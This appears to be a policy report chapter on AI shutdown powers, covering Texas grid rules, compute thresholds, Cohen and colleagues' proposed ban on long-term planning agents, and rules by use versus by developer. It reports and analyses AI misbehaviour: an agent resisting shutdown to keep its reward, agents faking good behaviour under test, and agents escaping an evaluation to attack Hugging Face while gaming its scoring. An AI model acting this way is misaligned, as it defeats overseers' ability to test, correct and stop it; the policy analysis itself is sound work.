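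The same month, the commission approved rules on staying connected through brief faults. If ERCOT thinks a site is an imminent risk to the grid, it can disconnect it until the owner proves that the site complies. ERCOT counted 28 occasions since the start of 2023 when large computing sites dropped at least 100 megawatts. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued that Texas legislators had deliberately kept retail customers outside ERCOT's authority. According to Utility Dive, the commission's staff answered that authority delegated by the commission was enough. *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that both agencies still asked for more authority that month.

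In August the governor went further and paused new data-centre connections while the state audited a queue of 474 gigawatts. The commission adopted its general connection standards in September, after softening its first proposal. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) describes the changes. Refusing to connect a new data centre is a much gentler measure than disconnecting a running one, because no hospital depends on the new one yet.

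### Why the Texas law is not an AI kill switch

| | Texas law | American AI kill-switch bill |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep power flowing to other customers | Stop a dangerous model |
| Trigger | A shortage that ERCOT can measure | An incident that the Secretary determines has occurred |
| What must stop | The site's use of grid power | The model |
| Backup generators | Allowed, and sometimes required | No excuse for keeping the model running |
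| Preparation | Equipment in place before connection | Official checks only after an order |
| End of the order | When the grid recovers | Not specified |

A data centre could comply fully with a Texas order and keep running a dangerous model on diesel generators. One industry commentator told Utility Dive that sites like Crusoe's would now essentially need enough backup power to carry their full load. The law may therefore make data centres harder to stop by cutting their grid supply. ERCOT also couldn't use these powers just because it objected to what a model was doing.

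The Texas approach has features worth copying. ERCOT has to try other measures first, the equipment is in place before anyone needs it, and engineers can tell from the grid's frequency when a shortage has ended. An AI incident rarely has such a clear end. Officials may go on worrying about a repaired model indefinitely, so an AI law would need to put an expiry date on each order.

### Making a shutdown less harmful

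Customers have good reason to prepare for a shutdown even if the kill-switch bill fails. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more bills from September, the AI Emergency Button Act and one on standards for controlling AI agents. It advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. If the kill-switch bill passes, its instruction to consider disruption to infrastructure won't apply to individual orders.

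The least disruptive measure depends on what is wrong. If an agent is changing settings it shouldn't touch, removing its tools might stop a hospital's automatic ordering of supplies but keep its summaries of patients' records available. Removing tools wouldn't help if a model were explaining to criminals how to break into the hospital, because the explanation itself is dangerous. The developer would have to block certain answers or move all users to another model.

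Keeping an earlier version of a model ready for every customer would be expensive, but if essential services make 5% of requests, keeping it ready for them alone would take only about a twentieth of the developer's usual capacity. Customers would have to test their software on the old version from time to time, because instructions that work on a new model can fail on its predecessor. The old version may also have the same flaw as the new one, especially if the problem is a jailbreak that works on the whole family of models.

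It makes more sense to exempt particular tasks, for a few days at a time, than whole organisations, because a hospital's scan reader and the chatbot in its canteen app don't deserve the same protection. Cyber defence is the most difficult case because defenders and attackers want the same ability to find flaws in software. The June 2026 cutoff took one of the best tools for finding them away from organisations that were using it for repairs. Officials could let a small number of defenders keep using such a tool on closely monitored machines, which would be safer than leaving their ordinary accounts open.

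A contract with a second supplier gives only limited protection. Suppose three developers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests, and the largest has to stop. If all its customers move to the other two, those developers will together receive twice their normal traffic. Without spare capacity, half of all requests will fail, and a hospital's requests will be as likely to fail as anyone else's. If both remaining developers have agreed in advance to serve essential customers first, nearly all of those customers' requests should get through. The second supplier also has to use a different model and cloud region from the first, because products that share either can fail together.

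Rehearsals show which of these arrangements work. A water company could run without its scheduler for one night every three months, without telling the night shift which night. The developer should practise moving some real customers to the earlier version for an hour, and a data centre should rehearse a gradual shutdown with its grid operator. Texas regulators can require a site to have its disconnection equipment in place before it connects to the grid. Governments could ask for similar proof before a model takes over an essential service, while the old method still exists and failure would do little harm.

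### When a foreign government can cut the service

Even a country that has prepared for its own shutdown orders can lose a service when another country orders a shutdown. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Kelly that the UK's reliance on foreign technology gives other governments "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and storage, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services. The danger is real, although both companies would gain customers if people moved away from American suppliers.

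In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and messaging for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU had just sanctioned the company, and Microsoft, an American company, applied the sanctions to a business in India. Nayara went to court in Delhi and got its services back within days. The refinery could manage without email for a while, but it might have had a much harder time if Microsoft had been running the software that balanced its equipment.

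Essential-service status wouldn't solve this. If the UK designated an American model and required the developer to keep it running for British hospitals, the US government could still order the developer to stop. The developer would have to break one country's law, and would probably obey the government that can arrest its executives. British contracts could at least require the developer to help customers move their data and to warn them as soon as it learned of a foreign order, unless the order forbade the warning.

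Buying from a British company would help only if that company didn't depend on a foreign model. The surest protection is to run a copy of an open-weight model on machines inside the country, where a foreign government could not easily switch it off. The model may be less capable than the best hosted models, and the hospital would have to pay for the hardware and for people to maintain it. British officials would also find it hard to switch the model off if it turned out to be dangerous.

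## Selecting AI systems by technical make-up

A law that lets officials shut down AI has to specify which systems it covers. Some rules and proposals select systems by how much computing goes into training them, what kind of goal they pursue, or how independently they act. This approach, called regulation by architecture, lets officials single out a dangerous model before anyone connects it to a water supply or a hospital. But these technical features are only indirect signs of danger.

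### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to make the estimate. For many language models, the developer can multiply six by the number of parameters, or weights, and by the number of tokens, the fragments of words in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies the formula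 to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released for download in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than three times the EU threshold.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand B200s running at 40% of top speed would cross the EU threshold in about 13 days. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of smaller models, uses this method to calculate 4.6 × 10²³ operations for the largest, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

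The Commission counts most computing that improves the model, including computing used to generate private training data that the developer later discards. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. Estimates can be off by up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the developer has to provide the evidence and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by showing that the model has good safeguards.

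Compute is an especially practical criterion because developers know roughly how much a model will use before training starts. The Commission expects developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, adds that cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a high threshold spares companies with little money.

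*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US has yet set up an independent way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips. Officials would need some such check before they could order a model shut down for exceeding a limit.

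### Where laws draw the line, and what a cost test changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. It mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and places the heaviest duties on companies with large revenues.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered a model copied from one of these if the copying cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes to bring it closer to California's law.

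The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would select models only by cost, with a threshold of $100 million at US cloud prices. If Nvidia's older H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 26 million chip-hours and cost about $51 million.

| Rule | Threshold | Would Llama 3.1 405B cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
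| California's law | 10²⁶ operations | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $100 million of computing | Probably not |

As chips improve, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more computation. At the same assumed price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s but about 1.6 × 10²⁶ on B200s. If the threshold is instead a fixed number of operations, it covers models that get cheaper to build every year. A cost test also leaves more room for argument, because the result depends on which prices the regulator uses.

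Proposals for an international ban differ far more on the training compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and the two most permissive above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. The strictest limit would have prohibited the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which has been publicly available for download since 2024.

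### Efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. DeepSeek built its R1 model on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1 still rivalled the leading American reasoning models of the time on many tests.

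The EU threshold also covers too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. It added that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission can change the number without a new law. It made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in September.

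Whether an update should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would have to rise as the leading companies use more computing power for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development, warns that efficiency gains reduce the computing power needed for a highly capable model. A threshold meant to cover any model above a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall.

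A shutdown power has more to do with how dangerous a model is than with how it ranks against others. A model that can break into a water company's control system is no less dangerous once 20 better models exist. Erben and colleagues point out, however, that a compute threshold becomes steadily worse at tracking a fixed level of ability. Raising the threshold would make the EU's list manageable, but it would leave out more of the older and more efficient models.

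### Computing after training, and copies of large models

A reasoning model does extra computing while it answers (during inference), which lets it try several approaches and check its work. Erben and colleagues say this has weakened the link between training compute and ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing training-compute rules and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

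*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much to answer. But a developer can't know in advance how much inference compute each customer will use. The water company could let its pump scheduler run for two seconds or ten minutes before answering, and that choice might move the same model across a legal threshold.

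Osogami, a researcher at IBM, adds that researchers understand much less about how ability grows with inference than with training. Several companies can run copies of one agent in parallel without knowing about one another. An agent can save its results and reuse them later, so it is unclear where one run ends. Some agents also keep learning while they work, so inference becomes training.

Distillation, or training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "parent", causes another problem because the Commission's guidelines exclude the computing used to train the parent. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes two trillion tokens of private training text for a student with eight billion parameters. Training the student takes about 10²³ operations. Generating the text, which the Commission does count, adds about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The total is about a sixth of the EU threshold, even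 if training the parent took several times the threshold. The student will usually be weaker than its parent, but it may keep the ability that worried regulators, and it can run on far cheaper machines.

The usual reply is that compute should only decide which models get a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using compute to find potentially worrying models, and measured capabilities to decide when a developer must add safety measures. This argument supports a reporting duty well, because a developer that reports unnecessarily loses little, but it is a poor defence of using compute alone to decide which models officials may switch off, since a distilled model could cause the same emergency and remain outside the law.

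### A ban on capable long-term planners

A law could prohibit a particular kind of system instead of counting operations. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose this for "long-term planning agents" in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024). They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

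Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to get more of it. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Michael Cohen, the lead author, argued that a very advanced agent of this kind will be good at getting reward, and that getting as much as possible over a long period means removing anything that might interrupt it. If the water company rewarded an agent for low electricity bills over the next ten years, the agent would have a reason to stop engineers from turning it off.

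The full argument, which Cohen developed in an earlier paper, rests on several assumptions. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, and it must be willing to experiment when the benefits of learning seem to outweigh the drawbacks. It must consider it possible that tampering with the source of its reward would benefit it, and it must be able to try this without losing too much. It must also have some way to take control. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject the conclusion. Cohen accepts that safe long-term planners could exist in theory, but says nobody knows how to build one.

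The researchers think testing can't solve this. To find out whether an agent would escape, a tester has to give it an opportunity. The agent might escape if the opportunity is real, and a sufficiently clever agent may notice a fake one, behave well and wait for its release. Cohen argues that years of successful tests on weaker agents would give no evidence of how the first agent able to recognise a test would behave.

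The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports part of this, because it showed that testing an agent can cause an emergency. But the agents were apparently trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which falls well short of trying to take lasting control. A failed test can also be informative, since misbehavior gives the developer a good reason not to release the agent, so the testing argument applies only to agents that pass.

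### Controls on the means of building one

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a paper from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, Cohen and colleagues propose that governments act before a dangerous agent exists. Governments would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Mandatory reporting would help officials find unlawful projects.

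Osogami quotes the test that Cohen and colleagues suggest, under which a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. The ban would therefore not require proof that a particular agent can escape. In the interview, Cohen proposed listing those abilities and then estimating the computing and type of training needed to produce them. He called a limit on the number of computing operations "crude" and was unsure where to set it, suggesting 10 to the power of twenty-something or perhaps thirty-something. Those figures could differ by a factor of more than a billion, so the proposal is far from a rule an inspector could apply.

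The design test would still leave much AI legal. It would allow a program that plans a reservoir's water levels for the next year, because the program, despite its long planning horizon, isn't capable enough to threaten anyone. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, however well they do it, because he expects their actions to remain about as competent as a person's.

He has designed another possible exception, an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. It would have no incentive to influence the world outside. But it would schedule pumps badly, because it couldn't respond to the tanks every fifteen minutes.

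The strongest practical objection is that today's leading models don't fit neatly into either category. Developers first train them to imitate human text, then improve them with reinforcement learning. Cohen called this an "unholy hybrid" in 2024 and thought the reinforcement learning was still weak. Developers have relied on it much more since. In *Thomson*, two stages, one of them reinforcement learning, together used 85% of the computing for the largest model. Regulators would have to decide how much of this training turns an imitator into a planner, and their answer might put many products already on sale at risk.

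### Deciding what counts as an agent

Rules that single out agents in general are no easier to apply. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It warns that a definition limited to the two highest autonomy levels, 4 and 5, would exempt level 3 agents, which can already use tools and carry out multi-step plans. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers systems that plan across multiple steps "using AI agents", wording that leaves open what an AI agent is.

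A model can become an agent after its developer releases it, for example when an engineer at a water company connects it to the pumps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for focusing on models and systems when an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings.

Osogami proposes regulating how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that every sequence of, say, 99 actions carries very little risk, regulators could allow 100. They could raise the limit as evidence accumulates, and permit longer sequences that closely resemble ones already known to be safe. The limit would apply however the developer trained the agent, so it avoids the problems with both training and inference compute.

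But the number of actions is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The pump scheduler issues about 35,000 schedules a year, nearly all of them routine, while another agent could delete a hospital's records with a single command. Osogami assumes that developers can recognise and exclude actions that are harmful on their own, which is difficult when an ordinary command is harmful only in some circumstances. A person who has to click "continue" after every hundred schedules may also stop reading them.

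### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that developers must not build systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence until somebody can guarantee that they are secure. Autonomy means acting independently, generality means handling many kinds of task, and intelligence means doing them well. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

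Aguirre would still allow "Tool AI", which people can control and use for their own purposes. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins can excel at that task without being able to act on its own. A driverless car acts by itself but can't write a legal contract. Under this approach, the water company could keep a specialised scheduler, even one that ran the pumps unaided. A scheduler built on a frontier model with wide access to the company's computers might have all three properties.

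None of the three has an agreed unit, so Aguirre also relies on computing limits. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, he would ban systems above 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second for speed, with regulation starting at 10²⁵ and 10¹⁸ respectively. Reaching the higher speed limit would take about 44,000 B200 chips at top speed, and reaching the lower one about 440. Aguirre would enforce the limits through law and hardware, and make developers of such systems strictly liable for harm.

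The speed limit partly resolves the objection about inference, because it can apply to running a finished model as well as training it. It doesn't address Osogami's point about parallel copies. A company could run ten groups of 30,000 chips, each below the limit, and let agents in different groups exchange messages. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the ten groups as a single system.

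The compute limits also match the three properties imperfectly. A huge weather model could exceed 10²⁷ operations with little autonomy or generality, while a small distilled agent could have a lot of both and use far less computing. Aguirre's test describes the danger better than a compute limit does, but the limit is something an inspector could check.

### Measured dangerous capabilities

Governments could also select models by the abilities they show in tests. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends formal standards for when and how developers measure certain abilities. Some of these abilities threaten the public directly, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Others make AI systems riskier in general: working alone for long periods, automating AI research, and undermining human control. METR also suggests that governments prepare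 to require reporting and outside oversight above some scale.

A capability test measures what somebody could make a model do, so it doesn't select systems by use. If the pump scheduler runs on a model that can write cyberattacks, the model has that capability even though the water company never uses it. The test isn't purely technical either, because two models with the same training compute can get very different results.

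EU law already lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Doing so would close part of the gap left by the compute threshold.

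A specialised biology model could be very dangerous and still fall outside the systemic-risk category, because the law limits that category to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that can generate language, images or video. Other models can qualify if they handle a wide range of tasks, but it is debatable whether designing many kinds of protein is general enough. The Commission also put off further work on its systemic-risk criteria in 2026, according to LexisNexis.

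Tests take place after at least some training, when a dangerous model may already exist, and they can miss abilities that testers fail to draw out. Cohen's objection is most serious for tests of whether a model would undermine human control, because a model able to do that might also hide the ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore keeps compute as the trigger for a pause and uses test results to adjust the threshold over time. This would help with steady efficiency gains, but a single small model with an unusual ability could still fall below the threshold.

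Regulators also have to decide whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. The EU guidelines ignore safeguards when classifying a model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, would get the same classification. This makes sense for deciding which companies must prepare for a shutdown, because a jailbreak can quickly remove a safeguard. An official deciding whether to order a shutdown should also consider the product people are using, including its safeguards. Otherwise, a well-protected model would be as easy to shut down as an unprotected one.

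## Selecting AI systems by use, and how the two approaches compare

The main alternative to regulation by architecture is regulation by application, which selects AI systems by what people use them for. Rules of this kind could cover the pump scheduler because a city's water depends on it, even if a student could have trained its model on a laptop. They would not cover even the most capable model in the world if people used it only to write emails. The choice also affects who has to act, because rules about models mostly lead to orders to developers, while those about uses mostly affect the hospital, bank or water company that runs the system.

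### The EU list of high-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product that an outside body already has to check, such as a lift or a medical device, or its purpose can be on the Act's list of particular uses. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under employment, for example, it includes software that filters job applications but not software that books interview rooms.

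Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions and marketing. A provider that sells a general chatbot and tells customers not to use it for hiring has not sold a high-risk system. If an employer uses the chatbot to filter applicants anyway, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act describes four kinds of task that may qualify:

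- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date
- improving work a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a report
- spotting patterns in past decisions without replacing them, such as noticing that a teacher has marked one class unusually harshly
- preparing material for a person's decision, such as translating documents for a judge

None of these exemptions covers software that profiles people. For other systems, the provider decides whether an exemption applies and records its reasons before it sells the system. Regulators can overrule the provider and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

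The list works best for uses that legislators could foresee. It has no entry for writing software or finding security flaws, so the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have been classified as high-risk even as a finished product. The European Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but adding a ninth would take new legislation.

A broader definition causes different problems. Texas legislators considered one until March 2025 in HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that this could cover every small choice that leads to the final decision. A shop that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who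 saw the advertisement. The paper concludes that rules about uses can burden far more businesses than rules about models, although supporters often present rules about uses as the lighter option.

### Sector regulators and the British argument for neutrality

Governments can also regulate uses without listing them, by relying on the regulators that already supervise each industry. A water regulator knows which hospitals stand on high ground and how long the water in their tanks will last, which matters more to a safe shutdown than any detail of the model. However, a fault in a widely used model can appear in many industries at once. Under Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, 12 regulators would share the work, so each might see a single odd failure without any of them noticing the pattern.

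In September 2026 a British minister argued that cyber law should target critical organisations and stay neutral about technology. On this view, a water company should have to keep its systems secure whether the threat comes from a faulty valve controller, a careless contractor or an AI agent, and the law would not need rewriting whenever new kinds of software appeared. Such a law can still require companies to think about AI. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* records a similar explanation from February, that firms managing other companies' IT would have to consider the latest tools attackers might use, including AI.

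Several peers wanted the bill to name AI. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its list of regulated digital services, partly to find out whether the existing wording already covered language models and agents. The amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* would also let officials regulate a small digital company if its service posed a disproportionate risk for its size. The peers' case has merit because a duty on the water company doesn't bind the model's developer. The company can disconnect a faulty scheduler, but only the developer can repair it for everyone.

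Lord Clement-Jones also proposed combining the two approaches. Ministers would define "frontier" systems by training compute, capabilities or other features. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could inspect such a system, set standards for it and have it suspended, but only if its capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities.

A law about critical organisations can also cover the AI developers that supply them. Smith says the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a "critical supplier", and worries that this would discourage foreign developers from serving Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Another peer, Lord Ravensdale, wanted to stop regulators from designating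 a supplier merely because one essential service depended on it. His amendment would exempt a firm that made a scheduler for a single water company, but could still cover a developer whose model ran 40 utilities.

The government hasn't been entirely neutral itself. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes the government's late amendments, which would let ministers single out a risky supplier whatever its technology. In the same month as the minister's argument, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that the government was considering taking a power to limit the availability of AI that seriously threatens national security. Neutrality makes sense for a water company's everyday duties, but it is harder to defend in an emergency that starts with one model and affects companies in several industries.

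### California's bill for a "full shutdown"

The two approaches clashed most directly over SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The shutdown would have had to cover the training itself.

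The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer directly controlled, so nobody would have had to retrieve copies that others had downloaded. A developer planning a shutdown would also have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large groups of chips would have needed a way to shut down any training or models a customer ran on them.

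SB 1047 would have required companies to have an off switch for their AI systems, write a safety plan, and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Officials would not have had their own switch, but the attorney general could have sued companies that didn't meet these requirements. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

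Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He argued that it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

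The complaint about small models was valid. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's thresholds. But selecting models by where they are deployed wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. A small biology model that could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous on any computer, and its user would be unlikely to declare a high-risk use.

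The complaint about basic functions is weaker. SB 1047's duties would have applied to the model as a whole, because a model that summarises emails may also be able to write code for a cyberattack. Developers would not have had to write a new safety plan for each task.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act imposes publishing and reporting duties and requires the largest developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut anything down. It still selects models by training compute, wherever people deploy them, and adds a $500 million revenue test for the heaviest duties. SB 1047 may therefore have failed more because of the burden it imposed than because of how it selected models.

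Other states have followed, and by August 2026 three had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Hoover Institution (2026) reports that state legislators introduced about 370 AI-related measures of all kinds that year.

### Testing the case for rules about uses

The case for regulating uses depends on three claims: that harm arises when somebody uses a model, that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and that the business deploying it knows the setting best. If all three are true, officials should write rules for settings and give their orders to deployers.

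Harm usually arises in use. The city's water tanks run low because the scheduler is connected to real pumps. But with a general-purpose agent, the harm may be unrelated to the use a regulator approved. Suppose the scheduler breaks into an electricity company's website to get prices a few minutes early. A water regulator who had checked every pumping schedule would have missed the break-in.

Theft of a model's weights is a harder case for this claim. The damage comes when the thief runs the model, but a thief won't register with a regulator or obey an order to stop. The best opportunity to prevent the damage is while the developer is still guarding the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer can lose something just as valuable as a model, such as an algorithm that lets a foreign rival build its own powerful models.

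Harm can also occur during testing, before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. Testing could be counted as a use, but if "use" covers everything anyone does with a model, including training it, then it no longer distinguishes the systems to be regulated from the rest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that recent escapes from test environments pose real risks, and says that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

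The claim that danger depends on the setting is much stronger. The same model can suggest recipes in a kitchen and set drug doses in a hospital, and it would be wasteful to apply hospital rules to the kitchen. But an agent's setting can change in seconds. If an engineer gives a scheduling assistant the password to a pump controller, the assistant becomes much more dangerous even though its official use stays the same. A regulator that reviews uses once a year may miss the change.

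The setting also affects the risk from stolen weights and from tests, but a list of uses doesn't capture this, and the EU list includes neither setting. A thief can remove the safeguards that made the original service fairly safe. Developers often remove safeguards for tests too, so a test environment with a hidden route to the internet may be a more dangerous place for a model than any customer's office.

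Deployers often know very little about the model, though they know their own equipment better than any developer could. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users generally can't detect a tendency to deceive that developed during training, and may be the people deceived. A water company that rents a scheduler from a software firm may not even know which model runs it. If a model is stolen, the deployer who knows the setting is the thief. During testing, the developer is the deployer, so a rule that relied on the deployer's knowledge would still have to cover developers.

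Rules about uses therefore work well for protecting a known service from an AI system that the service's owner has chosen to install. They do little about a model that nobody has deployed yet, or one whose user doesn't intend to obey the law.

### Testing the case for controlling developers

People who prefer to regulate developers argue instead that a model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, that only the developer can change them, and that an order to the developer therefore removes the danger everywhere at once.

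Training creates much of a model's ability, but an agent's abilities also depend on the tools, software and computing power around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with a powerful agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Connecting the two can create a risk that neither poses alone. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computing to train. Someone other than the developer can build either kind of system.

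Organizations that use a model, as well as its developers, can control what it can do. The water company can disconnect the scheduler from the pumps without changing the model's weights, but a law that addressed only developers might not require it to do so.

The developer is almost the only one who can protect a model's weights before they are stolen. After a theft, it has no special control over the stolen copy, so a shutdown order to the developer would cut off legitimate customers without stopping the thief. The same applies to copies of an open-weight model.

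The case for rules about developers is strongest in testing, because only the developer can isolate the test, watch the agents and end their programs. But developers can still fail to control their models, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped, so these rules also need to include inspections or outside monitoring.

If prevention fails, the likely targets can still protect themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, including by using frontier models for defence. A water company that keeps its pump controls off the internet is safer from attacks using any model, whoever developed it. Controlling developers is necessary to address the dangers that arise inside their laboratories, but it can't replace duties on the businesses that connect models to important equipment.

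### Selecting companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to select the companies that build the most powerful systems. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. A covered company's duties could extend to all its risky activities, including how it stores model weights, vets staff and uses models internally.

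They compare this with the regulation of banks. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. A safe financial product, by contrast, can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. A hosted model is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on the developer's security and on constant updates.

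Selecting companies also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A law about models might require a safety report for each new model, and developers would argue over whether an update had created a new model. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, as well as whenever it made a particularly risky decision.

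If a law applied only after a developer found a dangerous ability, some developers would have a reason not to look. A spending test also avoids this incentive because it applies whatever the developer finds.

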